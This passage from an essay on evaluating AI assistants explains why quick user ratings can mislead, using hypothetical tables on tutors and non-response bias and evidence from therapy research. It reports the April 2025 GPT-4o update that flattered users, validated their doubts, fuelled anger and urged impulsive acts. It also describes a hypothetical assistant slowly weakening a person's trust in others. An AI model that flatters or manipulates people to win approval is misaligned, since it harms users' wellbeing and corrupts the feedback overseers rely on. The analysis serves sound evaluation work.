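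Some harms can be seen only across many replies. Li, Jiang and Liu imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer may be kind and plausible, so a judge would approve of it, yet over many conversations the assistant may make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. To detect this, the operator has to study how people change over time.

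### What the GPT-4o tests measured

Randomisation removes confounding, but the result still applies only to the outcome the experiment measured. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI later explained that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company soon withdrew the update.

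Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and A/B tests seemed to show that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the test results over the expert testers.

The A/B tests may well have correctly shown that users preferred the new version, since people often like agreement. OpenAI's error was to treat that preference as evidence that the update was good for users. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

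OpenAI had also made more use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy, and it acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Testing a model on ratings similar to those used in training is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because a model that has learned to flatter will score well on the test too.

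### When ratings and later benefit disagree

Several studies described earlier measured both an immediate reaction and a later outcome. In the vaccine trial, most of the chatbots' effect on parents' intentions had faded after 45 days, and parents did not report more vaccinations. In the Othello study, players who later did well alone had found the assistant slightly less easy to use than other players had.

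Loneliness may show a similar gap. Li, Jiang and Liu note that studies have found people feel less lonely just after using AI companions. But in Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, a companion chatbot had no significant average effect on people's social health. These studies involved different people and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive.

It might seem enough to check that users who give high ratings also do well later. But this correlation can be positive even when choosing the assistant with better ratings would harm users. Suppose chance assigns students to a tutor that asks questions or one that gives answers:

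| | Tutor that asks questions | Tutor that gives answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students who give a thumbs-up | 60% | 80% |
| Of these, pass an exam | 70% | 55% |
| Of the others, pass | 45% | 30% |
| All students who pass | 60% | 50% |

With either tutor, students who give a thumbs-up are 25 percentage points more likely to pass, perhaps because able students enjoy their lessons more. Yet the tutor with more thumbs-ups has the lower pass rate. To learn whether ratings can stand in for exam marks, the operator has to compare versions of the tutor rather than individual students. It can check past A/B tests that recorded both measures to see whether the version with better ratings usually had better exam results too.

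A good record in past tests that compared small changes in layout or length provides little evidence about a new model that is much more likely to agree with users.

### Ratings that nobody gives

Most users never rate a reply, and those who do may differ from the rest. Random assignment does not solve this, because each version of an assistant can affect who leaves a rating. Suppose two versions are each randomly assigned to 1,000 users. Disappointed users of version A complain as often as satisfied ones praise it, but disappointed users of version B mostly leave without rating it, which can make B look better than it is.

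| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 600 | 500 |
| Satisfied users who give a rating | 180 (30%) | 150 (30%) |
| Dissatisfied users | 400 | 500 |
| Dissatisfied users who give a rating | 120 (30%) | 50 (10%) |
| Positive ratings, as a share of all ratings | 60% | 75% |

Version B satisfies 10 percentage points fewer users, but its ratings look 15 points better. Adjusting for users' age or earlier activity would not correct this if disappointment itself stops people from rating.

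We can learn very little from ratings without assumptions about the people who don't give them. On Crisis Text Line, texters rated 29% of conversations, and 87% of those ratings were positive. The share of conversations that satisfied the texter could have been anywhere from 25%, if none of the unrated ones did, to 96%, if all of them did.

One remedy is to contact a random sample of the people who gave no rating and try hard to get an answer from each. In the example, 800 users of version B gave no rating, and 350 of them were satisfied. If the operator got answers from a random 100 of these 800, about 44 would say they were satisfied. Applying that share to all 800 and adding the 150 positive ratings gives about 500 satisfied users, the correct total. This works only if nearly everyone in the sample replies.

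Therapy researchers face the same difficulty. Goldsmith and colleagues' analysis of the psychosis trial used alliance ratings from the fourth session, but 45% of the treated patients had no rating from that session. Their method allows for missing ratings, but it assumes that the recorded data explain which ones are missing. That assumption could fail if patients who disliked their therapist stopped coming. In the study by Beierl and colleagues, the number of patients rating the alliance fell from 152 after the first session to 105 after the fifth. They found no significant sign that early alliance or symptoms affected which patients were missing symptom scores after the fifth session, but that check could not detect whether a patient's relationship with the therapist had gone wrong between the early ratings and the fifth session.

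### What quick ratings are good for

Ratings are easy to collect and arrive within seconds, whereas an exam mark may take months. They are especially useful for finding failures. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a sudden rise in thumbs-down ratings after an update gives the company good reason to investigate the update or withdraw it. Such a warning can be valuable even if the ratings are too biased to show which of two working versions helps people more.

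Early ratings can also identify people who need attention. The alliance in the first five sessions predicts the outcome of therapy only modestly, but a therapist who sees a low score in week two can still ask what is wrong. A tutoring service could likewise offer a student a human teacher after a run of poor ratings. It would need to know only that the ratings helped to find the student's trouble in time, not whether bad replies had caused it.

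An operator deciding which version to keep can combine quick and slow measures. It might use ratings to reject obviously bad versions within a day, then follow a random sample of users of the remaining versions until the exam. The sample should be large enough to detect a worthwhile difference in marks, and the operator should decide in advance which result would stop a release even if users liked the new version a lot.
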